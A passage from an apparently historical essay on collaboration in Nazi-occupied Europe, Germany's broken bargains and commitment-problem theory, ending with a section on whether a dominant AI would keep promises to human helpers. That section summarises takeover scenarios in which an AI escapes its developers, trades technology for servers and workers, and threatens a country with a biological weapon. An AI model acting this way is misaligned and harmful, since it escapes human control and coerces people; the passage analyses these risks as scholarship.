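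Members of Nazi organisations had risen further above their fathers than other men had, especially if they belonged to the Nazi Party or the SS. But the difference disappeared once Blum and de Bromhead took account of the job each man had trained for. A labourer's son who had trained as a teacher, for example, had already risen through his education. They conclude that the members already differed from other men and that membership itself brought no direct career reward. They found the same for men who had joined early.

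This result has several limitations. If the party helped some members get their training, the method would miss part of the reward. The files did not record earnings, and data on occupations would not show bribes or stolen furniture. Only about 2 per cent of the men, roughly 300, belonged to the Nazi Party, and the sample excluded officers, who were more likely to be senior members. Blum and de Bromhead also cite an estimate by Ferguson and Voth that firms with Nazi connections had returns 5 to 8 per cent higher than their competitors, so owners may have gained where ordinary members did not.

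*Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of the German party's membership, concentrates on who joined. Nothing comparable to Blum and de Bromhead's work seems to exist for Norway or the Netherlands. Damsma and Schumacher did not compare their 45 members with similar people outside the party. The German result may not apply to the occupied countries, because German officials there could replace a mayor with a party member. This gave men with modest qualifications an unusually good chance of promotion.

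### Why Germany usually paid

Henneicke's men handed over their prisoners a few at a time and could stop if the Germans did not pay. Each hunter therefore risked only a few guilders, and the Germans would have lost his future captures if they had cheated him. De Clercq had no such leverage because he had pledged his whole party before agreeing on terms.

Wilhelm Harster, the head of the German security police in the Netherlands, offered the bounty, set its rate and could also pay it. The staff who collected it worked for offices under his command. Terboven, by contrast, had given Quisling a date for a peace treaty that only Hitler could grant.

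The payments also cost Germany very little. At the standard rate, 8,500 arrests cost less than one day's basic pay for 30,000 men on the same wages as Henneicke's. France supplied the money in Paris, and much of the property across Europe was taken from Jews. None of these rewards gave a collaborator any say over borders, armies or the future of his country, so Hitler had no reason to withhold them.

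Cheating may have been more common than is known, because most of the column's receipts have disappeared and a bounty hunter on trial after the war had little reason to tell the court that the Germans owed him money.

### Dismissal, revenge and confiscation

A collaborator could lose his income as soon as the Germans no longer needed him. The column operated for only about half a year, though most of its men later found similar work. As Germany retreated, the people who had protected collaborators also fled or lost power. Joanovici adapted by denouncing Lafont, whom the French police arrested in August 1944.

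Others did not live to enjoy their gains. The Dutch resistance killed Henneicke in December 1944, and the French resistance killed Achille Boitel, an aircraft-engine manufacturer who had traded with the Germans. Szkolnikoff escaped to Spain but died near Madrid in June 1945, probably when French agents tried to kidnap him.

Dutch courts tried most of Henneicke's men between 1947 and 1949. According to TracesOfWar, the courts passed many death sentences, but the authorities commuted almost all of them to life imprisonment and had released most of the prisoners by 1960. Willem Briedé, who had led the group with Henneicke, fled to Germany and was never punished.

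France set up committees in October 1944 to confiscate profits from the black market and trade with the enemy. Pierre Mendès France, the economy minister, warned the cabinet that most offenders would escape unless the state took a census of private fortunes. The committees had too few trained investigators, and many traders had kept no honest accounts. By 1948 the public had begun to sympathise with people accused of trading food illegally.

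The French state often struggled to collect what it was owed, though Mouré and Grenard reject the usual view that the confiscation effort was a complete failure. At Vanves, near Paris, the treasury had recovered only 18.5 per cent of 422 million francs in confiscations and fines by the end of 1950. The committees had set some fines so high that they did not expect full payment. Profits from the seizure of Jewish businesses played only a minor part in their investigations.

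In 1949 a court sentenced Joanovici to five years in prison for economic collaboration and ordered the confiscation of his assets. He was out of prison by 1952, rebuilt his scrap-metal business while under house arrest in a hotel room, and died poor in 1965.

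## Sigmaringen and the other refuges of 1944 and 1945

As the Allied armies drew near, collaborators needed shelter more than money, and shelter was almost the last thing Germany could still give them. In the late summer of 1944 tens of thousands of Dutch, Flemish and French collaborators fled to Germany, many with their families. Pétain and Laval went too, but only because the Germans forced them to.

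### The removal of Pétain and Laval

By mid-August 1944 the Allies were approaching Paris, and Pétain and Laval were looking for a way to survive a change of power. Becker's *Die Trikolore vor Schloß Sigmaringen* describes how they tried to contact the Resistance, de Gaulle and the Allies. Laval also wanted to recall the pre-war parliament, and Abetz supported him for a few days.

On 17 August Berlin ordered Abetz to take the French government to Belfort, near the German border, with or without its consent. Cecil von Renthe-Fink, the former envoy to Denmark, now represented Hitler at Vichy and put the demand to Pétain, who refused repeatedly. The Germans then threatened to bomb Vichy. Pétain asked the Swiss envoy to witness the threat before he gave in, and German troops took him away on 20 August.

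From then on Pétain and Laval regarded themselves as prisoners and stopped governing, but they would not resign. This was awkward for Germany because, according to the popular history site HistoryNet, Hitler believed the French would accept only Pétain or a leader Pétain had approved, and Pétain would approve nobody.

In September the Germans moved the French leaders to Sigmaringen, a small town on the upper Danube with a castle belonging to the Hohenzollern princes. Many accounts date Pétain's arrival to 8 September, but Becker argues that he cannot have arrived before the 9th, because the prince was still moving out that day. The Gestapo interned the prince and his family in another castle, at Wilflingen. Its owner was in prison because his relative Claus von Stauffenberg had tried to kill Hitler in July.

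### De Brinon's commission and Doriot's committee

Ribbentrop wanted a substitute French government. Fernand de Brinon, Vichy's representative in Paris since 1940, became president of this "governmental commission for the defence of national interests". Marcel Déat took charge of French workers in Germany, and General Eugène Bridoux of the prisoners of war. Joseph Darnand, head of Vichy's paramilitary police, the Milice, was responsible for French armed units, and the newspaper owner Jean Luchaire for propaganda.

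The Germans gave the commission many of the outward signs of a state. They declared the castle and its office building extraterritorial, so in theory both lay outside German jurisdiction. From 17 September, the Milice raised the French flag over the castle every morning. Abetz's embassy moved there from Paris, and Japan and Mussolini's remaining state in northern Italy also sent representatives. The commission published 134 issues of a daily newspaper and broadcast for an hour and a half each evening.

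Germany granted all this in name only. The commission governed no French territory, and de Brinon joked that Darnand was minister of the interior "except there's no interior and no affairs". The roughly two million French prisoners and workers in Germany remained under German control. Becker finds that they did not accept the commission as their government, and neither did many of the collaborators in exile.

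De Brinon also failed to get Pétain's support. Pétain said only that he did not object to de Brinon continuing his work for interned French civilians. When de Brinon presented this as an endorsement, Pétain angrily forbade de Brinon to use his name. Pétain stayed away from the inaugural ceremony on 1 October, where de Brinon said that the commission stood beside the marshal.

Jacques Doriot, leader of the largest French fascist party, refused to join. The Foreign Ministry invited him to live at Wilflingen, but he settled on Mainau, an island in Lake Constance, and tried to become leader of all French fascists. The SS central security office proposed that he form a committee to unite the collaborators and organise resistance to de Gaulle inside France. As often before, two German authorities supported different men, though Ribbentrop also came to favour Doriot.

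The Germans then removed people who stood in Doriot's way. On 23 November Ribbentrop had Pétain's doctor and closest adviser, Bernard Ménétrel, arrested, probably to make Pétain more compliant. HistoryNet attributes the arrest to de Brinon, who may have requested it. Abetz, who opposed a Doriot government, lost his post soon afterwards. In January 1945 the Germans moved Laval and the other inactive ministers to Wilflingen.

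Doriot announced his "liberation committee" by radio on 6 January. He planned to reconquer France with French prisoners and workers, recruited by force if necessary. On 22 February he was driving to Sigmaringen to seal an alliance with de Brinon when an aircraft fired on his car and killed him. The aircraft was probably Allied, although some writers have suspected the Germans.

### The castle and the town

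Pétain lived in the prince's apartments and received six times the normal food ration. The Germans conscripted 53 of the prince's servants to look after the French in the castle, about 80 people by November. Pétain could go for walks and drives, but an SS escort followed him.

Conditions were much worse in the town. By late September about 2,000 French people had joined its 5,000 inhabitants, and estimates of the eventual number reach 6,000, including soldiers and forced labourers. Many slept in schools and gymnasiums and lived on potatoes and cabbage. They had left France in summer clothes, and influenza and tuberculosis spread during a very cold winter. Many children died. The novelist Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who was also a doctor, treated the sick. As a reward, Laval promised him the governorship of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland that de Gaulle's forces had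 held since 1941.

Some exiles found work with the commission. Luchaire employed more than 200 people at his newspaper and radio station, and later told his judges that 15 would have been enough. The jobs may have been a form of relief for refugees with no other income.

Others served in uniform. Darnand gathered a force of 10,000 at Ulm, according to HistoryNet, though that figure may include families. The SS put many of his men into its French division, Charlemagne, which suffered heavy losses in Pomerania early in 1945. Some survivors were still defending Berlin when it fell.

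The arrangement therefore mainly served Germany. It kept Pétain away from de Gaulle and the Allies, provided French spokesmen for German propaganda and supplied men for the front. The members of the commission gained about eight months of safety and comfort. Ordinary refugees got a roof and some protection from reprisals in France, where crowds and resistance fighters were killing suspected collaborators in the autumn of 1944. Pétain had not asked for shelter, but his removal later helped him argue that he had been Germany's prisoner.

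### Georges Scapini's refusal

Pétain could refuse to cooperate and still live in a castle, but Georges Scapini, his blind ambassador for prisoners of war, did not have that protection. Scapini chose to leave Paris for Germany in August 1944 to continue his work from Berlin (Chosalland, 2012, *Fonds Georges Scapini*). In October he met Pétain at Sigmaringen but refused to transfer his powers to de Brinon's commission.

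In December 1944 the Germans interned Georges Scapini in Lower Silesia. The Hoover Institution's *Georges Scapini papers* (2024) attributes this to his refusal to serve the Sigmaringen government. He resigned as the prisoners' official protector, and Bridoux took over what was left of his service. Close to a million French prisoners thus lost a representative who had some independence from that government.

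Scapini had negotiated with German officials for four years and had offered himself to Hitler as a hostage, yet he lost his freedom for declining to hand over his office. A less prominent exile could hardly feel safe refusing the Germans. They probably treated Pétain more gently because nobody else could give approval in his place, whereas Bridoux could easily take Scapini's job.

### Dutch families on the Lüneburg Heath

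On 5 September 1944, "Mad Tuesday", a rumour spread through the Netherlands that the Allies would arrive within hours. About 65,000 members of collaborators' families fled to Germany, according to NIOD. The evening before, Mussert had told his officials to move threatened women and children only as far as the north-east of the country. The men were to escort them and then return to serve in the Landwacht, the NSB's auxiliary police, according to a press report reproduced with the anti-Nazi poem *de nsb ers beven*.

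One woman described her escape in *NSB-ster, naar Duitsland gevlucht*, written near Nuremberg that October. Her packed train left The Hague more than two hours late and came under fire three times during the night. She was sure she would have been murdered if she had stayed, but she had left her elderly mother behind and did not know whether she would see her again.

Germany housed many of the Dutch refugees in camps on the Lüneburg Heath, south of Hamburg. *Bijzonder bestraft* (Meiboom, 2016) explains that in February 1945 Germany decided it needed the camps for its own people and sent the Dutch home. More than 15,000 crossed the border at Nieuweschans, in the northern province of Groningen. Some women and children may have returned earlier, since *NSB women's shelter camp De Beetse* (Deelman) records that Mussert put several hundred of them in a former labour camp in January. Deelman adds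 that many were hostile when they came back.

The shelter had lasted about five months. Germany then sent the refugees back to the people they had fled, though not directly into Allied hands, because the Netherlands north of the great rivers was still under occupation. Around 6,000 stayed in Groningen, where many residents despised them even more than local NSB members because they had run to Germany. After Canadian troops freed the province in April, the Dutch authorities and resistance fighters arrested the returned refugees along with thousands of local suspects. Meiboom counts more than 18,000 arrests there, and about 14,000 of those arrested never faced a special court or tribunal.

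### Flemish and Breton exiles

About 15,000 Flemings went into political exile. De Wever's chapter *VNV'ers in ballingschap (september 1944-mei 1945)* contrasts their chaotic flight with the propaganda of the VNV, which had assured members that its leaders were prepared for everything. On 30 August Reichskommissar Grohé told Elias that Germany would defend Belgium. The next day Gerard Romsee, the VNV's most senior official in the Belgian ministries, reported that other prominent Germans had told him they would leave without a fight. Trains and lorries set out from the cities over damaged railways and roads. The evacuation went so badly that Richard Jungclaus, the SS general responsible for it, later lost rank.

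Most Flemish political refugees also went to the Lüneburg area, where Elias's staff found them living in very poor conditions. VNV members there came under pressure to join DeVlag. In September Van de Wiele's organisation introduced compulsory labour service for young men and women, and youth service for men aged 18 and 19.

These rules made it easier to push young refugees into Langemarck, a Flemish Waffen-SS division whose formation Himmler had ordered on 18 September. The pressure varied from camp to camp. The SS also absorbed the Flemish Guard, which had guarded German installations in Belgium. A few hundred of its men refused and were allowed to join an anti-aircraft brigade or work in German industry. The German air force protected the brigade from being absorbed into the SS.

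Elias protested against the recruiting methods. This made him enemies, though De Wever doubts his later claim that the protest ended the methods. On 11 November the priest and poet Cyriel Verschaeve, a supporter of Van de Wiele, wrote to Himmler blaming Elias for the organisation's difficulties. Himmler ordered Elias's political removal, and the Gestapo took him from his lodgings on 9 January 1945. Elias, Scapini and Ménétrel all lost their freedom within seven weeks, each after obstructing a leader or committee that Germany wanted to promote.

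The Breton unit Bezen Perrot had no civilian refuge because its members already wore SS uniform. They reached Tübingen, in south-west Germany, in December 1944. Broderick describes how Lainé divided most of them into four groups of eight to ten later that month. One group joined the Waffen-SS, two trained in sabotage and radio work, and one was to make propaganda. As the Americans approached Munich the following spring, the sabotage and radio trainees received orders to return to Brittany as best they could and look for farm work where nobody knew them.

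### The Slovak and Croatian governments

Tiso's government left Bratislava shortly before the Red Army took the city on 4 April 1945, six years into a 25-year treaty of protection. The ministers took refuge in the abbey of Kremsmünster in Austria and surrendered to the American army there on 8 May. Tiso went on to Bavaria, where he hid in a monastery until American soldiers arrested him in June.

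Pavelić fled Zagreb on 6 May, when Germany could no longer shelter anyone. He escaped ahead of large columns of Croatian soldiers and civilians who were heading for Austria, hoping to surrender to the British. At Bleiburg, just across the border, British officers refused their surrender and left them to Tito's Partisans, who killed tens of thousands of those they captured.

### What happened to the leaders

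French troops entered Sigmaringen on 22 April 1945, a day after the Germans had taken Pétain away. He crossed into Switzerland and then gave himself up to the French. Laval flew to Spain, but under pressure from de Gaulle, Franco sent him back to Austria, where the Americans handed him over to the French. The French tried and executed de Brinon, Darnand and Luchaire. Scapini was sentenced in his absence to five years' hard labour in 1949, then returned to face a military court, which acquitted him in 1952.

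Most of those who escaped had help from churches, sympathisers or foreign governments. Déat hid in a monastery near Turin. Degrelle flew from Norway to Spain, which refused to give him up. Catholic clergy helped Pavelić reach Argentina and also helped his interior minister, Andrija Artuković, whom the British had captured and released. Artuković spent a year in Ireland under a false name before moving to the United States, according to History Ireland's *Irish post-war asylum*.

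Lainé reached Ireland too, and Welsh nationalists helped other Bretons get there. History Ireland estimates that the country took in fewer than 100 collaborators and other Axis refugees, while Britain admitted about 7,000 Ukrainian collaborators and family members. Belgian courts sentenced Elias and Van de Wiele to death, but neither was executed.

Quisling and Mussert had stayed in their own countries. A Norwegian court sentenced Quisling to death for treason and other crimes, and a firing squad shot him on 24 October 1945. A Dutch court sentenced Mussert to death for treason, and a firing squad shot him on 7 May 1946. A French court sentenced Pétain to death in August 1945, but de Gaulle commuted the sentence to life imprisonment, and Pétain died in captivity in 1951, aged 95. A firing squad shot Laval on 15 October 1945, after he had tried to poison himself. The Americans returned Tiso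 to Czechoslovakia, where a court sentenced him to death. He was hanged in Bratislava on 18 April 1947.

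## Why Germany broke its bargains: explanations since 1945

Collaborators, many of them on trial for their lives, were the first to explain why collaboration had brought so little. Defendants could help their case by saying that Germany had deceived them or that they had secretly won concessions. Historians could not test such claims properly until they had read the German files, and they still disagree about which German motives mattered most.

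### The defence at the trials

Vichy's defenders made two main claims, both of which Atkin's *Collaboration* treats as myths. They said that Germany had pressed for collaboration and Pétain had shielded the French from "Polandization", the treatment Hitler gave Poland. They also said that Pétain had played a double game, keeping up secret contacts with Britain while appearing to help Germany. Horne's *The Paxton Revolution* describes how Vichy's open supporters used an extreme version of the "shield and sword" argument to rehabilitate themselves.

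Pétain did play a double game for a few days in November 1942. After Darlan agreed to a ceasefire with the Allies in North Africa, Pétain publicly disowned him. But according to Böhme, he secretly sent Darlan messages in a code that Vichy had hidden from the Germans, saying that his official orders resulted from German pressure and that he fully approved of what Darlan had done. Laval knew nothing about these messages. They came two years after Montoire, when Germany was losing in Africa, and do not explain the offers Vichy made in 1940 and 1941.

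In the summer of 1942 Laval agreed to hand over about 10,000 foreign Jews from the unoccupied zone, hoping to get better treatment for Jews with French nationality in return. He sacrificed the foreign Jews for a concession that Germany could withdraw whenever it liked, and Germany went on to deport thousands of French Jews too.

German officials explained the failure by saying that a sensible policy had been available and Hitler or a rival had ruined it. Böhme concedes that Abetz's plans for France may have been unrealistic, but puts most of the blame on Hitler, who did not understand that collaboration required political concessions. To Mispelkamp, Admiral Boehm seemed at times more concerned in his book on Norway with clearing Admiral Raeder's name than with describing the navy's aims there.

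In his memoirs, Quisling's secretary, H. F. Knudsen, presented the quarrels among the Germans as an advantage. He argued that almost every German organisation in Norway had a different idea of how to achieve Germany's aims, which left Quisling free to choose what suited Norway best. Knudsen carefully avoided discussing the support Quisling had received from the German navy.

### What the German files changed

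When Robert Paxton began his research in 1960, Vichy's own archives were still closed. He could interview survivors, but they had reason to justify themselves, so the captured German files were especially valuable. He told Dawsey that Robert Aron, whose history of Vichy was then the standard one, probably did not read German.

Others had looked beyond the trials before Paxton. *Vor und nach Paxton*, an essay on research into Vichy, names several forerunners, including the German historian Eberhard Jäckel. Jäckel (1966) devoted *Frankreich in Hitlers Europa* to German policy towards France, six years before Paxton's book appeared.

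Paxton had expected his footnotes to impress French scholars and his conclusions to put off ordinary readers. When his book came out in French in 1973, a journalist praised it in Le Monde and a scholar attacked it in a political science journal. Some readers on the left disliked his finding that most French people had supported Pétain in 1940. Younger French historians later gained access to more French archives and mostly agreed with him. Farquet, reviewing the debate, describes the book as the accepted key reference on Vichy.

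The trials had mainly been about whether the defendants had helped Germany, but the German files allowed historians to study what Germany had wanted from its collaborators. De Jonghe and later De Wever used German records to study Belgium in this way. For Norway, Hans-Dietrich Loock published a large study of Quisling, Rosenberg and Terboven in 1970, but it does not examine the period after September 1940 in detail.

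In 1985 Mispelkamp used captured naval records to fill part of this gap. He suggests that others had neglected the quarrels between German officials in Norway because many of the Norwegian historians whose work was available in English had close ties to the resistance and wrote mainly about it, while Quisling's supporters preferred not to dwell on his German backing.

*Ein Reich, zwei französische Wirklichkeiten* (Aglan, Chapoutot and Guieu, 2026) examines both the French and German sides and argues that the two governments misunderstood each other because they judged the balance of power differently. Vichy thought it could negotiate as an equal and no longer be treated as a defeated country. Hitler expected France to become a vassal and a supplier to the German war economy. Vichy wanted collaboration to lead to peace, but Germany wanted it only to help win the war.

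This account explains French disappointment well, but "misunderstanding" is a little generous, because by the end of 1941 Hitler had ignored Vichy's April plan and Göring had refused to accept Pétain's list of requests. Laval still wrote warmly to Ribbentrop in May 1942, offering French workers and asking for a more constructive policy in return.

### Race, victory and plunder

Nazi racial doctrine left little room for equal partners. This explanation fits Ukraine best, since Hitler wanted Ukrainian land for German settlers and could not have given Ukrainians a real state without abandoning that aim. He also considered the French racially and socially decadent. According to Aglan and colleagues, he expected France to become a weak, mainly agricultural country living on tourism and fashion, and said in April 1942 that it would spend the next fifty years working off its guilt for the Treaty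 of Versailles.

But racial doctrine does not explain who received a state. Nazis regarded Norwegians and Flemings as fellow Germanic peoples but gave neither a state, while the Slovaks and Croats, who are Slavs, had governments of their own. Being "Germanic" could even be a disadvantage, because it made a people a candidate for annexation. Some Germans considered the Bretons a Nordic type, and Göring and Werner Best supported Breton separatists for a time, but the German military commander in France later told his offices to stop supporting them.

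Hitler's refusal to settle Europe's future before victory explains many of the individual rebuffs. He postponed a decision on Belgium in July 1940 and later told Quisling that a peace treaty would have to wait until the war was won. The main exception is Slovakia. Before the war began, Hitler guaranteed its independence for 25 years.

Hitler also briefly abandoned this policy in November 1942. At midday on the 8th, hours after the Allies landed in North Africa, he asked Vichy whether it would fight Britain and America alongside Germany. If so, he was ready to go with France "through thick and thin". Laval avoided answering. By the time Laval reached Munich two days later, Darlan had accepted a ceasefire and Hitler was no longer interested in an alliance. Hitler wanted French help in occupying Tunisia, but he refused even to guarantee that Italy would not take it. The offer had included no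 terms, so it is impossible to know what France would have received for accepting.

Another explanation is that Germany valued food, labour and weapons more than French or Belgian goodwill. Göring said in August 1942 that France was conquered territory and that collaboration meant the French delivering goods until they could deliver no more. That May, Ribbentrop had answered Laval's letter by saying that Germany had no use for assurances and that France should prove its goodwill by its actions. German officials then demanded railway equipment, merchant ships, the output of the French explosives industry and twice as much food, and offered nothing significant in return.

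Denmark does not fit this explanation. Germany wanted Danish food at least as much as French food, but it got large deliveries by leaving the Danish government in place and respecting some of its wishes. Taking goods conflicted with keeping goodwill only where Germany thought it could get the goods without goodwill.

### Rival German agencies

Collaborators often blamed the broken bargains on rivalry between German agencies, and the Flemish Legion shows how that rivalry could destroy an agreement. By the time the recruiting officer Karl Leib signed the contract with De Clercq, Leib's chief, Gottlob Berger, had decided to replace him, and Leib's successor was in Belgium. Four days after the signing, Hans Jüttner, who was responsible for training SS recruits, ordered the Flemings into a different unit. According to De Wever, Jüttner apparently did not know about Berger's political plans for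 the men.

The commander of the training camp was so angry about the promises that he talked of putting Leib in a concentration camp. Reimond Tollenaere, a senior VNV man among the volunteers, wrote to De Clercq that Leib had cared only about reaching his quota of recruits. At the same time, Berger was quarrelling with Reinhard Heydrich, who accused him of interfering in SS policy for the occupied countries. De Clercq therefore faced several competing offices within the SS alone.

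Toulon is a strong case against this explanation, because Hitler himself gave the guarantee and broke it, and no rival office had cancelled it. When German troops entered southern France in November 1942, he agreed to leave the French fleet at Toulon alone. Its two commanding admirals had given their word of honour that they would stay in port, take no action against Germany or Italy and defend the base against an Allied attack. Less than three weeks later Hitler sent troops to seize the ships, claiming without proof that the admirals were planning to escape to the Allies. Böhme finds that they had not broken their word, though he adds that Pétain's secret messages to Darlan make Hitler's distrust easier to understand.

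Norway is a mixed case. The navy supported Quisling, while Terboven worked against him. This division gave Quisling false hope and helped Terboven keep him waiting. Goebbels complained in his diary in November 1940 that Hitler was dissatisfied with Terboven's work, probably because the navy had misled him. But Hitler knew what Quisling wanted and refused it himself. Mispelkamp concludes that the quarrel between Boehm and Terboven was more about form than substance.

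### What collaborators had to offer

Some collaborators got little because they had little to trade. The Breton nationalists had few followers and no administration, so Germany could drop them and lose almost nothing. But France had a fleet, an empire and large industries in 1940, and it still did not get a peace settlement. Even collaborators who had something Germany wanted could get little if Germany expected to obtain it without giving anything in return.

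A cooperative state was usually more useful to Germany than a fascist party. According to a University of Sydney review of Paxton's book, Germany at first occupied France, a country of about 45 million people, with only 40,000 men because French officials and police did so much of the work of occupation. Even after occupying the whole country, Germany kept up the idea of a sovereign French government because, according to Böhme, it looked better abroad and a French government made France easier to administer and exploit.

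German officials also had a low opinion of French fascists. Bernhard Payr, who supervised literature in Rosenberg's organisation, thought only Marcel Déat among the politicians and the writer Jacques Benoist-Méchin among the intellectuals were suitable model collaborators.

However, Germany sometimes removed governments that were useful to it. Lithuania's provisional government was helping German commanders in the summer of 1941, but Germany dismissed it because Hitler wanted to annex the country.

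These explanations describe what Germany wanted and which collaborators it found useful. They do not fully explain why collaborators so often could not make Germany keep its side of the bargain once they had kept theirs. Political scientists studying the causes of war have developed a theory of this problem.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a bargain would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* to explain why states fight costly wars when a peaceful agreement would leave both better off. If no higher authority can enforce the agreement, a state may refuse it because it expects the other state to break its word.

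Fearon argues that the two sides may distrust each other even if neither is hiding anything. He imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a man who has been shot cannot retaliate.

The same reasoning applies to a helper who must deliver before a stronger partner pays. Suppose that:

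- the help is worth 10 to the stronger side and costs the helper 4;
- the stronger side promises a payment that costs it 6 and is worth 6 to the helper.

Suppose the help is worth 10 to the stronger side, the promised reward is worth 6, and the helper loses 4 by providing the help. If both keep the bargain, the stronger side gains 10 − 6 = 4 and the helper gains 6 − 4 = 2. But once the stronger side has the help, it can keep the full 10 by withholding the reward, and the helper loses 4. A helper who foresees this will refuse to start, and both sides will miss a bargain that would have benefited them.

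The promise becomes more believable if the stronger side will need help again. Suppose that the helper will stop for good after one broken promise, and that there is the same chance, q, of another exchange after each one. By breaking its promise, the stronger side saves 6 now but gives up a gain of 4 in every future exchange. Those future gains are worth, on average:

4 × (q + q² + q³ + …) = 4q ÷ (1 − q)

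For the stronger side to keep its word, the chance of another exchange (q) multiplied by the value of the help must be at least as large as the payment. Here the help is worth 10 and the payment is 6, so q must be at least 0.6. Above that, the stronger side gains by keeping its word.

The following table changes one or two of the numbers at a time. An outside penalty is any loss that a court, an ally or another power would impose on the stronger side for breaking its promise.

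| Situation | Payment due | Chance of another exchange | Future gains lost by not paying | Outside penalty | Does it pay to keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help needed only once | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Help possibly needed again | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Help probably needed again | 6 | 0.8 | 16 | 0 | Yes |
| Help possibly needed again, with some enforcement | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | Yes, since 4 + 3 is more than 6 |
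| Help probably needed again, but force would bring a gain of 3 each time | 6 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | No |
| Small payment for help that costs the helper less than 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.25 | 0 | Yes |

The row about force matters most for an occupied country. If the stronger side can gain 3 each time by coercion, a willing helper adds only 1, so the stronger side loses much less by breaking its word. Vichy's position worsened in this way in 1942, when Sauckel could credibly threaten to take French workers whether or not Laval cooperated.

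The helper must also be able and willing to stop helping. De Clercq complained when the SS broke its contract about the Flemish Legion, but he kept recruiting, so the SS lost almost nothing. General Plechavičius did tell his Lithuanian soldiers to go home in 1944, and the Germans arrested him. Like Fearon's gunslinger, Germany could prevent the other side from retaliating.

### When helping makes the helper weaker

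Help can also change the balance of power between the two sides. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Robert Powell analyses a political party in power that may later lose it and must decide whether to make an investment that would benefit the country. In the simplest version, whoever holds power in each period takes everything available.

Suppose there are 100 units to take in each of two periods. Investing costs 10 in the first period and adds 20 in the second, so it is worthwhile for the country. If the party has a 60 per cent chance of staying in power, it can expect:

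- without investing, 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160;
- with investing, 90 + 0.6 × 120 = 162.

The party therefore invests. But if investing would reduce its chance of staying in power to 50 per cent, it can expect only 90 + 0.5 × 120 = 150, so it is better off doing nothing. The country loses a good investment because nobody can guarantee the party a share of the results after it loses power.

The VNV faced a similar danger. De Clercq knew that recruiting for the SS might cost him his best followers, and the volunteers did give the SS a chance to win young Flemings over to annexation.

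A promise of reward "after victory" has the same weakness, because it comes due when the stronger side least needs help. In Powell's theory, a side that expects to become weaker can rely only on what it receives now and what it can still secure for itself later. By that standard, Hitler's 1943 promise of a free Norway was worth very little, even if he meant it when he made it.

Fearon and Powell were writing about states and rival political groups, so applying their work to collaborators is an analogy. Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" could become a catch-all label for failed agreements. The best statistical evidence he cites for the effect of shifting power comes from American state politics, where parties expecting to lose control are more likely to constrain their successors. He accepts that this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, and occupied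 Europe was an extreme case.

### Denmark, Quisling and the bounty hunters

The theory explains fairly well why the Danish ministers did better than Quisling. Germany needed the order and food they supplied every month, and the ministers could cut these off by resigning. In return, Germany mainly had to leave their government alone, which was easy while Denmark stayed quiet.

By August 1943 unrest had made the arrangement with the Danish government less useful to Germany. Losing the cabinet also harmed Germany less than the ministers had implied when they threatened to resign, because the permanent officials then kept the country running.

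Quisling's most valuable help to Germany was the information and encouragement he gave before the invasion of Norway, and Germany did not need that help again. After the invasion, Terboven could govern without him. Rewarding Quisling with the peace treaty he wanted would also have reduced Hitler's control over a coast that Hitler considered vital.

The payments to Henneicke's bounty hunters resemble the last row of the table. Each was so small that even a modest chance of further arrests made it worth paying.

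The theory explains Germany's behaviour better than that of the collaborators. In the worked example, a helper who expects a broken promise refuses to help. Most Lithuanians did refuse the SS recruiters in 1943, but a commitment problem alone cannot explain why many collaborators elsewhere helped. They misjudged Hitler's intentions, shared his aims or, like Jüri Uluots in Estonia, feared the Red Army more.

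### The objection from ideology

A historian of Nazism might object that this explanation wrongly treats Hitler as weighing gains against losses. He often refused bargains that would have helped his war effort. He approved the expulsions from Lorraine just when his commanders wanted French help in Africa, and in 1941 he ignored Melnyk's unconditional offer of Ukrainian soldiers. On this view, Hitler wanted land and racial domination, and would have wanted them whatever the chance of future dealings.

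Defenders of the model usually reply that Germany's ideology determined how much it would lose by making a concession. Hitler regarded the Baltic countries as future German land, so granting them autonomy would have set back his aims far more than giving collaborators a few local offices in Belgium. Applying the model requires knowing what each side wanted, which can include racial aims. But if every refusal is taken as proof that Germany had too much to lose, no refusal can count against the model.

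A fairer test is to look at cases in which Hitler's needs changed while his beliefs stayed much the same. France partly fits. Hitler despised the French throughout, but he reduced their occupation costs when he needed Syrian airfields in May 1941 and offered them an alliance on the day of the Allied landings in 1942. He lost interest each time their help became less useful or less likely.

The Baltic countries do not fit the explanation that Germany conceded more when it needed more help. Its need for soldiers grew sharply between 1941 and 1943, yet Hitler still would not grant them autonomy. Military need sometimes led him to reduce the payments he demanded or release some prisoners, but not to give up land he meant to keep.

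## Whether a dominant AI would keep its promises to human helpers

Some writers on AI risk ask what a promise is worth when the party making it may soon be too strong for anyone to enforce it. Quisling and De Clercq faced the same question. These writers imagine an AI system that seeks power but at first needs people to build, guard and run things for it. It might offer them technology or money now and good treatment later. Once it had its own robots and factories, its helpers would get only the treatment it then chose to give them.

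In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, described how an AI that had escaped its developers' control could approach a country lagging behind in AI and offer advanced technology in return for server farms and workers. He accepted that the government would have trouble trusting the AI. But the AI could immediately provide some benefits that the government could check, and it could point out that a rival might take the deal instead. Patel hoped that no government would be so foolish. Shulman replied that the AI might be a far better negotiator than any human politician and could also make threats. It might threaten a country with a biological weapon and promise to treat its people well if they gave in. The promise might be true, but they would find it hard to know.

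Writers on AI usually take their historical examples from colonial conquest. Shulman mentions Cortés's Mexican allies, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that collects analogies for thirteen risks of advanced AI, adds the East India Company and many others. People online sometimes call those who might side with an AI "quislings", but they don't say what Quisling asked for or received. No published work seems to compare an AI's promises in detail with the bargains collaborators made in occupied Europe.

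### The case that it would default

*AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a dominant AI would break its word. It describes a bargain in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. In exchange, the AI would devote a significant share of its resources to a future that people would consider wonderful. The bargain is with all of humanity, but most of the reasoning also applies to a bargain with a few helpers.

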